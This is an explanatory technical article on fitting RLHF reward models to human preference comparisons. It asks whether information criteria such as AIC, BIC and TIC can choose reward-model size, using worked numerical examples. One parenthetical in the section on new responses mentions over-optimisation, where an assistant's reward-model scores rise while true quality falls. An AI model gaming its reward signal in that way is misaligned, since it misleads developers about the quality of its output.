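# Complexity penalties for reward models and how learned preference models generalise to new prompts

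## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and the scores are meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices. It then scores responses to prompts for which nobody has compared responses, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that score well.

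A reward model with more parameters can match the human choices more closely. But a flexible enough model will match anything, so statisticians correct for this with complexity penalties, which are terms that are added to a measure of fit and grow with the number of parameters. The best known are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). A developer could compute one of these for a small and a large reward model to decide which to trust on new prompts, but whether that works depends on some details of how reward models learn.

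### From two scores to a probability

Each comparison is one data point, consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter shorter blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B says only that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the label is purely relative, so the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Annotators often rate the strength of a preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training.

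The usual way to get from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.3 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the model gives a 69% probability that the annotator picks A. The annotator picked A, so the loss on this comparison is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. If the scores were equal, the model would give each response a 50% probability, and the loss would be 0.693 whichever one the annotator picked. The log loss is the average of these losses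 over all comparisons, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Minimising log loss is the same thing as maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a parameter setting $\theta$ is the probability that the model, with those parameters, gives to all the labels the annotators actually produced. If the labels are independent given the texts, that is a product of $N$ factors, one per comparison. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by $N$ and flipping the sign gives the log loss:

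$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the chosen response and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one. The logarithm is an increasing function, so whichever $\theta$ minimises $L$ also maximises the likelihood. This matters because AIC and BIC both start from the maximised likelihood. The formula also shows what training does with the sky example. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $-(1-0.69) = -0.31$, so a training step widens the gap between A and B in proportion to the probability the model had put on the wrong answer. Pairs that the model already orders with confidence hardly move.

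The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this objective does not constrain absolute scores. Because both responses in a comparison share a prompt, adding a constant to every score under that prompt leaves the objective unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

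Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes this point about intransitive preferences. It also shows that, with $K$ responses and a fixed annotation budget, dropping the assumption and learning every pair separately raises the bound on the model's worst error by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$, because the model cannot pool the $K-1$ comparisons in which each response appears. A restrictive assumption can therefore improve accuracy when it is roughly right. What the scores should measure is also open to dispute. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) had people compare short stretches of behaviour in a grid world, and found that a score based on how far each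 stretch departed from optimal decisions predicted their choices better than the usual sum of rewards.

### What counts as size

A reward model for text has two parts. The backbone is a pretrained language model, which represents the prompt and response as a vector of numbers. The reward head is a small layer on top that turns the vector into a score. In Lambert's code the head is a single linear layer applied at the last token, with one weight per entry of the vector and one added constant. On a backbone with 4,096-entry vectors, such as Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to 4,097 numbers. (The constant cancels out of every score difference, so no quantity of comparisons can pin it down.)

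People who call one reward model bigger than another usually mean that its backbone has more parameters. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses backbones of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The number of parameters that are trained also depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the backbone's weight matrices unchanged and learn a correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 adjusts $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$, less than 1% as many. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses rank 16 for all its reward models, on backbones from 1 to 8 billion parameters. A developer can also freeze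 the backbone and train only the head. A model with a larger backbone can therefore have fewer trained parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model with adapters has far fewer than a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in full.

The head can also be made larger. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small multi-layer network. Adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units on top of a 4,096-entry vector adds about 4.2 million weights. Widening the head over a frozen backbone is closest to the textbook statistical case, where the inputs stay the same and only the number of coefficients varies. Swapping the backbone also changes the inputs to the head.

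### How use differs from training

A reward model in use may have to score responses to new prompts, score new responses to familiar prompts, or predict the judgments of new people. Lin and colleagues built separate tests for new prompts and new responses. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers judging both sets. For new responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and had versions of Llama-3-8B generate the responses, which GPT-4 judged under the dataset's original protocol.

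New responses are unavoidable in RLHF, because the assistant's answers change as it trains against the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between prediction quality on the training distribution and on the responses of the optimised assistant. (If training goes on until the reward model's scores rise while true quality falls, the result is over-optimisation.)

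Changing the responses may also reduce a reward model's accuracy more than changing the prompts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested both changes in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model that predicts preferences between English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated, and 64.4% with both translated. The sizes of these drops may not carry over to other cases, because the study used a single small model and translated prompts are an unusual kind of new prompt. But in a further experiment, even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the model's scores depended little on the prompt.

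*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how preferences differ with new annotators. It uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These comparisons are presumably easier than the rest, so Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound on disagreement between the groups.

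These changes are not all of one kind. Write the distribution of comparisons as a product:

$$p(x, y, y', \ell) = p(x, y, y')\; p(\ell \mid x, y, y')$$

Here $p(x,y,y')$ describes which prompts and responses occur, and $p(\ell \mid x,y,y')$ is the labelling rule, the probability of each label $\ell$ given the texts. Covariate shift is a change in which texts occur while the labelling rule stays the same. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles with the same labellers is close to pure covariate shift. In Jha's comparison, the texts are identical but the rule differs. A model that perfectly reproduced the crowd's unanimous verdicts would still pick a different winner from the experts on 9.2% of those items, so no model can match both rules. Under covariate shift there is a single rule to learn, and a better choice of model could in principle come closer to it.

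Many published tests change both the inputs and the rule for labelling them. Le and colleagues trained on one preference dataset and tested on others about the same broad topic, such as helpfulness, but the datasets differ in prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and the standards that annotators applied. Any of these differences could explain a fall in accuracy from one dataset to another. Similarly, LeVine and colleagues scrambled words at random and acknowledged that the original labels might no longer hold under heavy scrambling. The training comparisons cannot confirm that the same rule applies to prompts nobody has labelled, so this has to be assumed.

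### Overfitting and the limit set by disagreement

Overfitting happens when a model matches accidents of its training comparisons that will not recur. Log loss makes this easy. If a model is flexible enough to order every training pair correctly, each doubling of its scores lowers the training loss further, with no finite minimum. A correct gap of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.37, a gap of 1.6 gives 0.18, and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003. On a new comparison that the model gets backwards, increasing the gap from 0.8 to 8 raises the loss from 1.17 to about 8. Log loss on new comparisons therefore becomes much worse, even though accuracy on them is unchanged.

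Developers guard against overfitting mostly by stopping training early. Lambert reports that they typically train reward models for one epoch, a single pass through the data. He also describes a precaution from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. When annotators rank several responses to one prompt, every pair becomes a comparison, so nine responses yield 36. Because these comparisons share a prompt and draw on the same nine responses, they carry much less information than 36 unrelated ones. The InstructGPT team kept each prompt's comparisons in one batch and averaged their loss.

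Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That figure is not necessarily the ceiling on accuracy, though *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed a similar general hypothesis, that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

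A reward model can match human choices more often than two human answers agree with each other. Set ties aside, and suppose a person picks the more popular response with probability $p$, independently each time. Two answers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a model that always picks the more popular response is right with probability $p$. Agreement of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$, so the ceiling on accuracy would be 80%. If some comparisons are clear-cut and others close to coin flips, the ceiling lies somewhere between 68% and 80%. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by about eleven points either way. If $p = 0.8$ throughout, the lowest achievable log loss is 0.50 nats, not far below the 0.693 of a coin flip, and a training loss well under 0.50 would mean that the model had begun to memorise noise.

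The ceiling depends on whose labels the model has to predict. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models for reading brain recordings were not bound by the usual agreement between doctors on one dataset, because a single team had labelled it and a model can learn to copy that team. Preference datasets usually pool labels from many annotators, who often disagree. In Jha's data, the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time, including cases where one called a tie and the other named a winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to curate preference data, found that some preferences were ill-defined even under structured annotation protocols. Where several people have judged the same comparison, developers can use the share who preferred a response as a soft label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with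 Anchor Guidance* (2026) does, and train on 0.7 instead of rounding it to 1. Most comparisons have only one label, though, so developers cannot tell whether it reflects a real preference or a mistake.

### What the training comparisons leave open

Held-out comparisons from the training source will expose overfitting, but they are much weaker evidence about new prompts. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward head. Both kinds fitted the training data about equally well. On held-out comparisons from the same source, the ordinary kind was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, roughly a tie, but on datasets from other sources it was more accurate in over 90%. The study compared two designs rather than two sizes, but it still shows that training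 fit could not have predicted which kind would generalise better.

In one of Le and colleagues' results, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, beat a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 0.33 percentage points on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons. The ranking on new datasets varied: the larger model was 4.69 points better on UltraFeedback and 2.61 points worse on Anthropic Helpful. The larger model had learned from labels that the smaller one produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

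The question is therefore whether a developer can tell from the training comparisons alone which size of reward model will best score responses to new prompts. The developer can measure how well each candidate fits those comparisons and count its parameters, in any of the senses above. The developer must then use these measurements to estimate how well each candidate will do on new comparisons from the same source, and on kinds of prompts that the source never contained.

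## How information criteria charge for parameters

A developer using an information criterion computes it for each candidate model and picks the model with the lowest score. AIC adds 2 to the score for each parameter, while BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. Both penalties are derived from assumptions that a reward model can violate badly enough to make the score useless.

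### Why fit flatters a model by about k

Consider a model of preferences with one parameter, the probability that people prefer the longer of two responses. Suppose the true probability is 0.60, and annotators pick the longer response in 65 of 100 comparisons. Maximum likelihood then sets the parameter to 0.65. On these 100 comparisons the log-likelihood is −64.74 at 0.65 and −65.27 at 0.60, so the fitted value looks better than the truth by 0.53 nats. In 100 new comparisons people will pick the longer response 60 times on average, which gives an expected log-likelihood of −67.84 at 0.65 and −67.30 at 0.60. The fitted value is now worse than the truth by 0.54 nats. Fitting the parameter gained about half a nat on the old comparisons and lost about half a nat on new ones, so the training fit is too flattering by about one nat. (The remaining 2 nats between −64.74 and −67.84 are luck. This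 sample was easier to predict than average, and another might be harder.)

With $k$ parameters the same thing happens in $k$ directions. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of the $n$ training comparisons and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that maximise it. Write $\bar\ell(\theta)$ for the expected log-likelihood of $n$ new comparisons from the same source, and $\theta_0$ for the parameters that maximise that. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, splits the flattery into three parts:

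$$\ell(\hat\theta)-\bar\ell(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta_0)}_{\text{gain on old data}}+\underbrace{\ell(\theta_0)-\bar\ell(\theta_0)}_{\text{luck}}+\underbrace{\bar\ell(\theta_0)-\bar\ell(\hat\theta)}_{\text{loss on new data}}$$

The luck averages to zero, because $\theta_0$ does not depend on the sample. The gain and the loss are both drops in height near the top of a smooth hill. A smooth hill is close to a parabola near its top, so each of them is about

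$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}J\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $J$ is the curvature per comparison (the matrix of second derivatives of the expected log-likelihood, with the sign flipped). The curvature also determines how far $\hat\theta$ tends to land from $\theta_0$. If the model is correct, $\hat\theta-\theta_0$ is approximately normal with covariance $J^{-1}/n$. Sharp curvature makes an error of a given size more costly, but it also makes errors smaller, and the two effects cancel. What remains, apart from the factor of ½, is a sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables, whose average is $k$ whatever $J$ is. The gain is therefore $k/2$ on average, the loss is another $k/2$, and the training fit flatters the model by $k$.

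Subtracting $k$ from the maximised log-likelihood removes the bias. Akaike multiplied the result by −2, which gives

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

where $L$ stands for the maximised likelihood, not for the log loss. Dividing AIC by $2n$ puts it on a more familiar scale, as the training log loss plus $k/n$. This is an estimate of the log loss on new comparisons. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* expresses the same result through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On that account (2025), minimising AIC approximately minimises the divergence between the fitted model and the truth.

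The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Kitagawa points out that the variance of the luck term grows in proportion to the amount of data. Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons have much of this term in common, so the difference between their AICs is usually more reliable than either AIC alone.

### When the model family is wrong

The curvature cancels only if the model is correct. Otherwise the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is $J^{-1}IJ^{-1}/n$, where $I$ is the average outer product of each comparison's gradient with itself, and the flattery is $\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})$ instead of $k$. Takeuchi's criterion uses this trace as its charge. *Difference image analysis* (2015), a paper on choosing models for astronomical images, gives it as

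$$\mathrm{TIC}=2\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})-2\ln L$$

with both matrices estimated from the data.

For a linear reward head, $J$ and $I$ are easy to compare. Let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, $p$ the probability the model gives to the label "A preferred", and $q$ the true probability. Each comparison contributes $p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$ to $J$ and, on average, $\big(q(1-q)+(q-p)^2\big)zz^{\top}$ to $I$. These are equal when $p=q$. Where the model is overconfident, with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.6$, the weights are 0.09 in $J$ and 0.33 in $I$, which pushes the penalty above $k$. Where it is underconfident, with $p=0.7$ and $q=0.9$, they are 0.21 and 0.13, which pulls the penalty below $k$. A misspecified reward model will probably be overconfident on some comparisons and underconfident on others, so it is not obvious in advance whether AIC penalises too much or too little.

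Kitagawa measured the error by fitting a normal distribution, which has two parameters, to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. AIC assumes a bias of 2 here, but in simulations the bias was 3.57 with 100 data points and 3.50 with 1,600. The exact trace is 3.5, so TIC would correct the error if the trace were known. The trace has to be estimated from data, though, and the average estimate was only 2.59 with 25 points and 3.17 with 100.

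This instability is one reason why people seldom use TIC. Another is cost, because TIC needs the inverse of $J$. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) notes that the result fluctuates most when $J$ has eigenvalues close to zero. A reward head has an eigenvalue of exactly zero if the developer leaves in its added constant, which cancels out of every comparison. The inverse then does not exist, and the constant has to go before anyone can compute TIC. (It should not count towards $k$ in AIC either.)

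AIC may still work acceptably when the model is wrong. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) treats $k$ as a crude but stable approximation to the trace, and argues that badly misspecified models will not be selected anyway because they fit worse. The gap in fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the error in the penalty does not. This argument is much less reassuring if $k$ grows with $n$.

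### BIC and the cost of stating the parameters

Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 from a different quantity, the marginal likelihood. This is the probability a model family gives to the data after averaging over all its parameter settings, weighted by a prior $\pi(\theta)$:

$$p(\text{data})=\int e^{\ell(\theta)}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A family with many parameters can contain one setting that fits superbly and still have a low average, because most of its settings fit badly. With plenty of data, nearly all of the integral comes from a small region around $\hat\theta$, where the log-likelihood is again close to a parabola. Replacing it with that parabola turns the integral into a Gaussian one, which has an exact answer:

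$$\ln p(\text{data})\approx \ell(\hat\theta)-\frac{k}{2}\ln n+\Big[\ln\pi(\hat\theta)+\frac{k}{2}\ln 2\pi-\frac{1}{2}\ln|J|\Big]$$

The terms in the bracket do not grow with $n$. Dropping them and multiplying by −2 gives

$$\mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

The plausible range of each parameter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so 10,000 comparisons narrow it to about a hundredth of what one comparison would leave. Because only that fraction of the prior range fits the data, the penalty is $\ln 100=4.6$ nats per parameter, which BIC doubles to 9.2. Some papers skip the doubling and flip the sign, so that higher is better. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), for example, defines BIC as $\ell(\hat\theta)-\frac{k}{2}\ln n$.

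Discarding the bracket is harmless when $k$ is small and fixed, but for a head with 4,096 weights, $\frac{k}{2}\ln 2\pi$ alone is about 3,764 nats. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) lists the conditions behind the approximation: a large sample, a regular model (one in which the data can determine every parameter), a parameter count that stays constant as data accumulate, and an uninformative prior.

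Schwarz also assumed independent observations, as *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) notes, and preference data often violate this assumption. If annotators rank nine responses to each prompt, 10,000 comparisons come from only about 278 prompts. Using 278 as $n$ would lower BIC's penalty per parameter from 9.2 to 5.6. Dependent comparisons can also distort the fit term in both AIC and BIC. In the extreme case where a developer accidentally includes every comparison twice, any advantage in fit doubles while AIC's penalty stays at $2k$, so AIC favours larger models more without any new evidence.

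Rissanen reached the same formula in 1978 by looking for the shortest description of the data. To send all the labels to someone who already has the prompts and responses, one can send a model's parameters and then encode the labels using the model's probabilities. A good code uses $-\ln p$ nats for a label to which the model gives probability $p$, so the labels take $-\ln L$ nats in total. Each parameter takes about $\frac12\ln n$ nats, because the data only determine it to a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$. The total is half of BIC. This is the simplest version of the minimum description length principle. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys more exact versions that differ from BIC.

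### Best prediction or the true model

AIC and BIC have different purposes, so a disagreement between them is not necessarily a sign of a mistake. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) distinguishes asymptotic efficiency from consistency. AIC is asymptotically efficient when no candidate model is exactly true, meaning that the excess prediction loss of the model it selects approaches that of the best candidate as data accumulate. BIC is consistent when the candidates include the true model, meaning that its probability of selecting the best candidate, normally the true model, approaches 1.

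AIC and BIC differ in how often they keep a feature that has no bearing on preference. Fitting a weight for such a feature still lowers $-2\ln L$ slightly, by an amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This amount exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however much data there is. It exceeds 9.2, BIC's penalty at about 10,000 observations, only about 0.2% of the time, and BIC's penalty keeps rising with $n$. But a rule strict enough to exclude every useless feature also excludes weak features that would have improved predictions. Yang proved in 2005 that, for regression, no rule can be consistent and also keep its worst-case prediction error shrinking at the best possible rate. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) calls this the AIC–BIC dilemma, and *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture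 models* (2025) extends the result to a setting outside regression.

Which property matters for a reward model depends on whether a true model is among the candidates. Ding and colleagues show the difference with simulated time series that they predict from past values. If the data depend on the last three values, three is the best number to use, but if no finite number of past values captures the process, the best number rises with the sample size. Even when there is a true model, a smaller one can predict better, as happened at sample sizes of 100 and 500 for a series that depends on ten past values. Human preferences between texts surely resemble the process with no finite description, since nobody expects a list of 100 features, or 4,096, to contain everything people respond to. This favours AIC, because there is no true model for BIC to select and a developer who wants good scores has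 little use for consistency.

AIC and TIC also assume that new comparisons resemble those in the training data, so even a perfect complexity penalty would not directly estimate performance on a new kind of prompt.

### Three reward heads

In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 comparisons and a frozen backbone, and fits three linear heads: one on 13 features, one on 100 features that include those 13, and one on all 4,096 entries of the backbone's vector. The fit term is twice the number of comparisons times the log loss, so a log loss of 0.620 gives $2\times10{,}000\times0.620=12{,}400$.

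| Head | Training log loss | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, no parameters | 0.693 | 13,863 | 13,863 | 13,863 |
| 13 features | 0.620 | 12,400 | 12,426 | 12,520 |
| 100 features | 0.605 | 12,100 | 12,300 | 13,021 |
| 4,096 features | 0.560 | 11,200 | 19,392 | 48,926 |

AIC is lowest for the head with 100 features and BIC for the one with 13. The 87 extra features lower the fit term by 300, or about 3.4 each, which is more than AIC's penalty of 2 per feature but less than BIC's penalty of 9.2. Useless features would have lowered it by about 1 each, so at least some of the 87 carry information about preferences. Dividing AIC by $2n$ gives an estimated log loss on new comparisons of 0.621 for 13 features and 0.615 for 100, so the larger head looks slightly better for predicting preferences.

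The 4,096-feature head has the best training fit but the worst score on both criteria. Its estimated log loss on new comparisons is 0.560 + 0.410 = 0.970, well above the 0.693 from assigning each response a probability of 0.5. The exact figure is unreliable because AIC's derivation assumes that $k$ is small relative to $n$, and here $k$ is 41% of $n$. A common small-sample correction, derived for linear regression with Gaussian noise, would add about 5,700 to this head's AIC and only 2 to the 100-feature head's.

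The training log loss of 0.560 is suspiciously high. By the reasoning behind AIC, fitting 4,096 weights to labels unrelated to the features should lower the training loss by about $k/2n=0.20$, to roughly 0.49. The head therefore fits its training data worse than it should fit pure noise. Its training must have stopped well short of the maximum likelihood, which is normal for reward models that see the data once. AIC assumes the likelihood was maximised, so it penalises this head for flexibility that its training did not use.

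### A ceiling on the number of parameters

Because preference labels are binary, the criteria rule out large models before anyone looks at the data. A model gives each label a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood of all the labels together is at most 1, and $-2\ln L$ cannot fall below zero. Any model with $k$ parameters therefore has an AIC of at least $2k$. A coin flip has no parameters and a likelihood of $2^{-n}$, so its AIC is $2n\ln 2$. It follows that AIC ranks a model below a coin flip whenever

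$$2k>2n\ln 2,\qquad\text{that is, } k>0.693\,n$$

even if the model predicts every training label with certainty. The same steps for BIC replace $2k$ with $k\ln n$ and give a limit of $2n\ln 2/\ln n$. With 10,000 comparisons the ceilings are 6,931 parameters for AIC and about 1,505 for BIC. In practice they are lower still. If disagreement between annotators keeps the training loss at 0.50 or above, a model with more than about 1,930 parameters cannot beat the coin flip on AIC.

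A fully fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters far exceeds these limits. Its penalty is 16 billion under AIC and about 74 billion under BIC, compared with a total score of 13,863 for the coin flip. AIC's estimate of its log loss on new data would be 800,000 nats per comparison. The developer would need about 11.5 billion comparisons to raise AIC's limit to 8 billion parameters, and roughly 148 billion to raise BIC's. Low-rank adapters do not help much, since even a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 19 times as many parameters as AIC's limit.

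Information criteria also cannot usefully rank large reward models against each other. The AIC penalties for fully fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters differ by 14 billion. If both models fit 10,000 comparisons at least as well as a coin flip, their fit terms differ by at most 13,863. The smaller model therefore gets the better AIC score whatever the annotators chose. Yet fine-tuned reward models of this size do predict held-out comparisons better than chance, so the penalty is far too large.

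Part of the error comes from applying a formula outside the range where it holds. In the exact form of description length that Grünwald and Roos present, the complexity penalty is the logarithm of a sum over every possible data set, where each term is the highest likelihood the model can reach on that data set. For $n$ binary labels there are $2^n$ possible labellings and each term is at most 1, so the penalty never exceeds $n\ln 2$, however many parameters the model has. A model that can fit every labelling perfectly has a penalty of exactly $n\ln 2$ and adds nothing for errors, so its total equals that of a coin flip instead of exceeding it by billions. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* makes a related point about BIC: as the number of parameters $k$ approaches $n$, each additional parameter adds much less than $\frac12\ln n$ to the exact penalty.

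The tutorial also shows that the penalty shrinks if training stops before reaching the maximum likelihood, because the procedure can then fit fewer labellings well. This seems closer to fine-tuning a reward model for one epoch. Nobody can compute the exact penalty directly, because it requires a sum over every possible labelling of the data. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) points out that for logistic regression with only 100 data points, this sum has about $1.27\times10^{30}$ terms.

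### Where people use the criteria on choices

Information criteria can be useful for models of human choice that have few parameters. Economists and decision scientists fit discrete-choice models, which predict which of several options a person will take from attributes such as price and reliability. The standard version is a logistic model with one weight per attribute, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry with a linear head. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated people choosing between two options with 2 to 15 attributes and fitted four kinds of model to up to 300 choices. With 300 choices, a logistic model with 15 weights is far below AIC's ceiling of 208 parameters. The more flexible models generally predicted better than the logistic one, even with so little data.

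Cao and colleagues also fitted the models to real preferences about energy policy, where a twinned neural network (two copies of one network, one for each option) had the best BIC, at 13.351. That number is hard to reconcile with the usual formula. Since $-2\ln L$ cannot be negative, $k\ln n$ could be at most 13.351, which allows five parameters with ten choices and fewer as the number of choices grows. Perhaps Cao and colleagues counted the network's parameters differently or rescaled the score. A neural network's BIC means little unless the reader knows what was counted as $k$.

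AIC and BIC do not seem to be used for language-model reward models. A search of arXiv for papers from 2023 onwards that apply either criterion to them returned eight results, and none of the excerpts used one. A single query is weak evidence that no such study exists, but the absence would not be surprising. Developers already fit reward models by maximum likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, so they have a fit term, though not necessarily a fully maximised one. They lack a believable value for $k$. The nearest work in deep learning, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), computed AIC, TIC and WAIC for image classifiers. WAIC is a Bayesian criterion that replaces the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters.

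## Counting parameters in fine-tuned language models

AIC penalises an 8-billion-parameter reward model as if the preference comparisons used to train it had determined every parameter. Ten thousand comparisons cannot determine that many, and most of the parameters must stay close to their pretrained values. Statisticians have several ways to count only the parameters that the data determine. Some of these work well for linear heads, but none yet gives a usable count for a fully fine-tuned reward model.

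### Why the derivation fails

AIC's derivation assumes that the log-likelihood is smooth with a single maximum, and that training ends there. For a fine-tuned language model, the log-likelihood is flat in some directions. A low-rank adapter's correction to a weight matrix is a product $BA$. If the adapter has rank 16, replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$ gives exactly the same correction for any invertible 16 by 16 matrix $R$. A rank-16 adapter with 131,072 parameters therefore has 256 directions in which the parameters can move without changing any score.

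A shortage of data creates far more flat directions. As with a linear head, each comparison adds a term $p(1-p)\,gg^{\top}$ to the curvature, but $g$ is now the gradient of the score difference with respect to all the parameters. Each term curves the log-likelihood in only one direction, so 10,000 comparisons leave at least 7,999,990,000 flat directions in an 8-billion-parameter model. The estimated curvature matrix $J$ then has no inverse, so TIC can't be computed. The determinant of $J$ is also zero, so the term in $\ln|J|$ that is dropped as negligible in deriving BIC is infinite.

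Statisticians call such models singular. Theory about reward learning often assumes that the model is not singular. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), for example, assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like $J$ is positive. This assumption is reasonable for a linear head on distinct features, but an adapter's redundant directions violate it no matter how many comparisons there are.

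Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually stops well before it maximises the likelihood. As a result, many parameters barely change and can fit little noise.

### Linear heads with many features

A linear head on a frozen backbone usually has no redundant directions, so the main difficulty is the ratio of features to comparisons, $k/n$. If some choice of weights orders every training pair correctly, no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because scaling those weights up always improves the fit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) starts from an old result by Cover for labels that are coin tosses. As the data grow with $k/n$ fixed, the probability that some weights order every pair correctly goes to 1 if $k/n$ is above ½ and to 0 if it is below.

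AIC can be far too lenient. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons with random labels and a head with 6,000 features. Some choice of weights almost certainly predicts every label, so $-2\ln L$ can get arbitrarily close to zero and AIC approaches 12,000. A model that gives each label a probability of one half is exactly right, but it scores 13,863. Lower scores are better, so AIC ranks a head that has memorised noise above the correct model. BIC avoids this mistake because its penalty for the head is about 55,000.

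When the labels do depend on the features, the data become separable at a lower ratio. Candès and Sur derived the threshold for normally distributed features:

$$h(\gamma)=\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(tV-Z)_+^2\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of the true score differences, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. $V$ is the size of the true score difference divided by $\gamma$, with a positive sign if the annotator picked the higher-scoring response and a negative sign otherwise. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. If there is no signal, $V$ is also a normal variable, the best $t$ is 0, and the expectation is ½, which is Cover's result. A stronger signal makes $V$ mostly positive, and a negative $t$ then brings the minimum below ½. The formula also holds for models without an intercept, which is the relevant case for comparisons, and it closely matched simulations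 with 4,000 observations.

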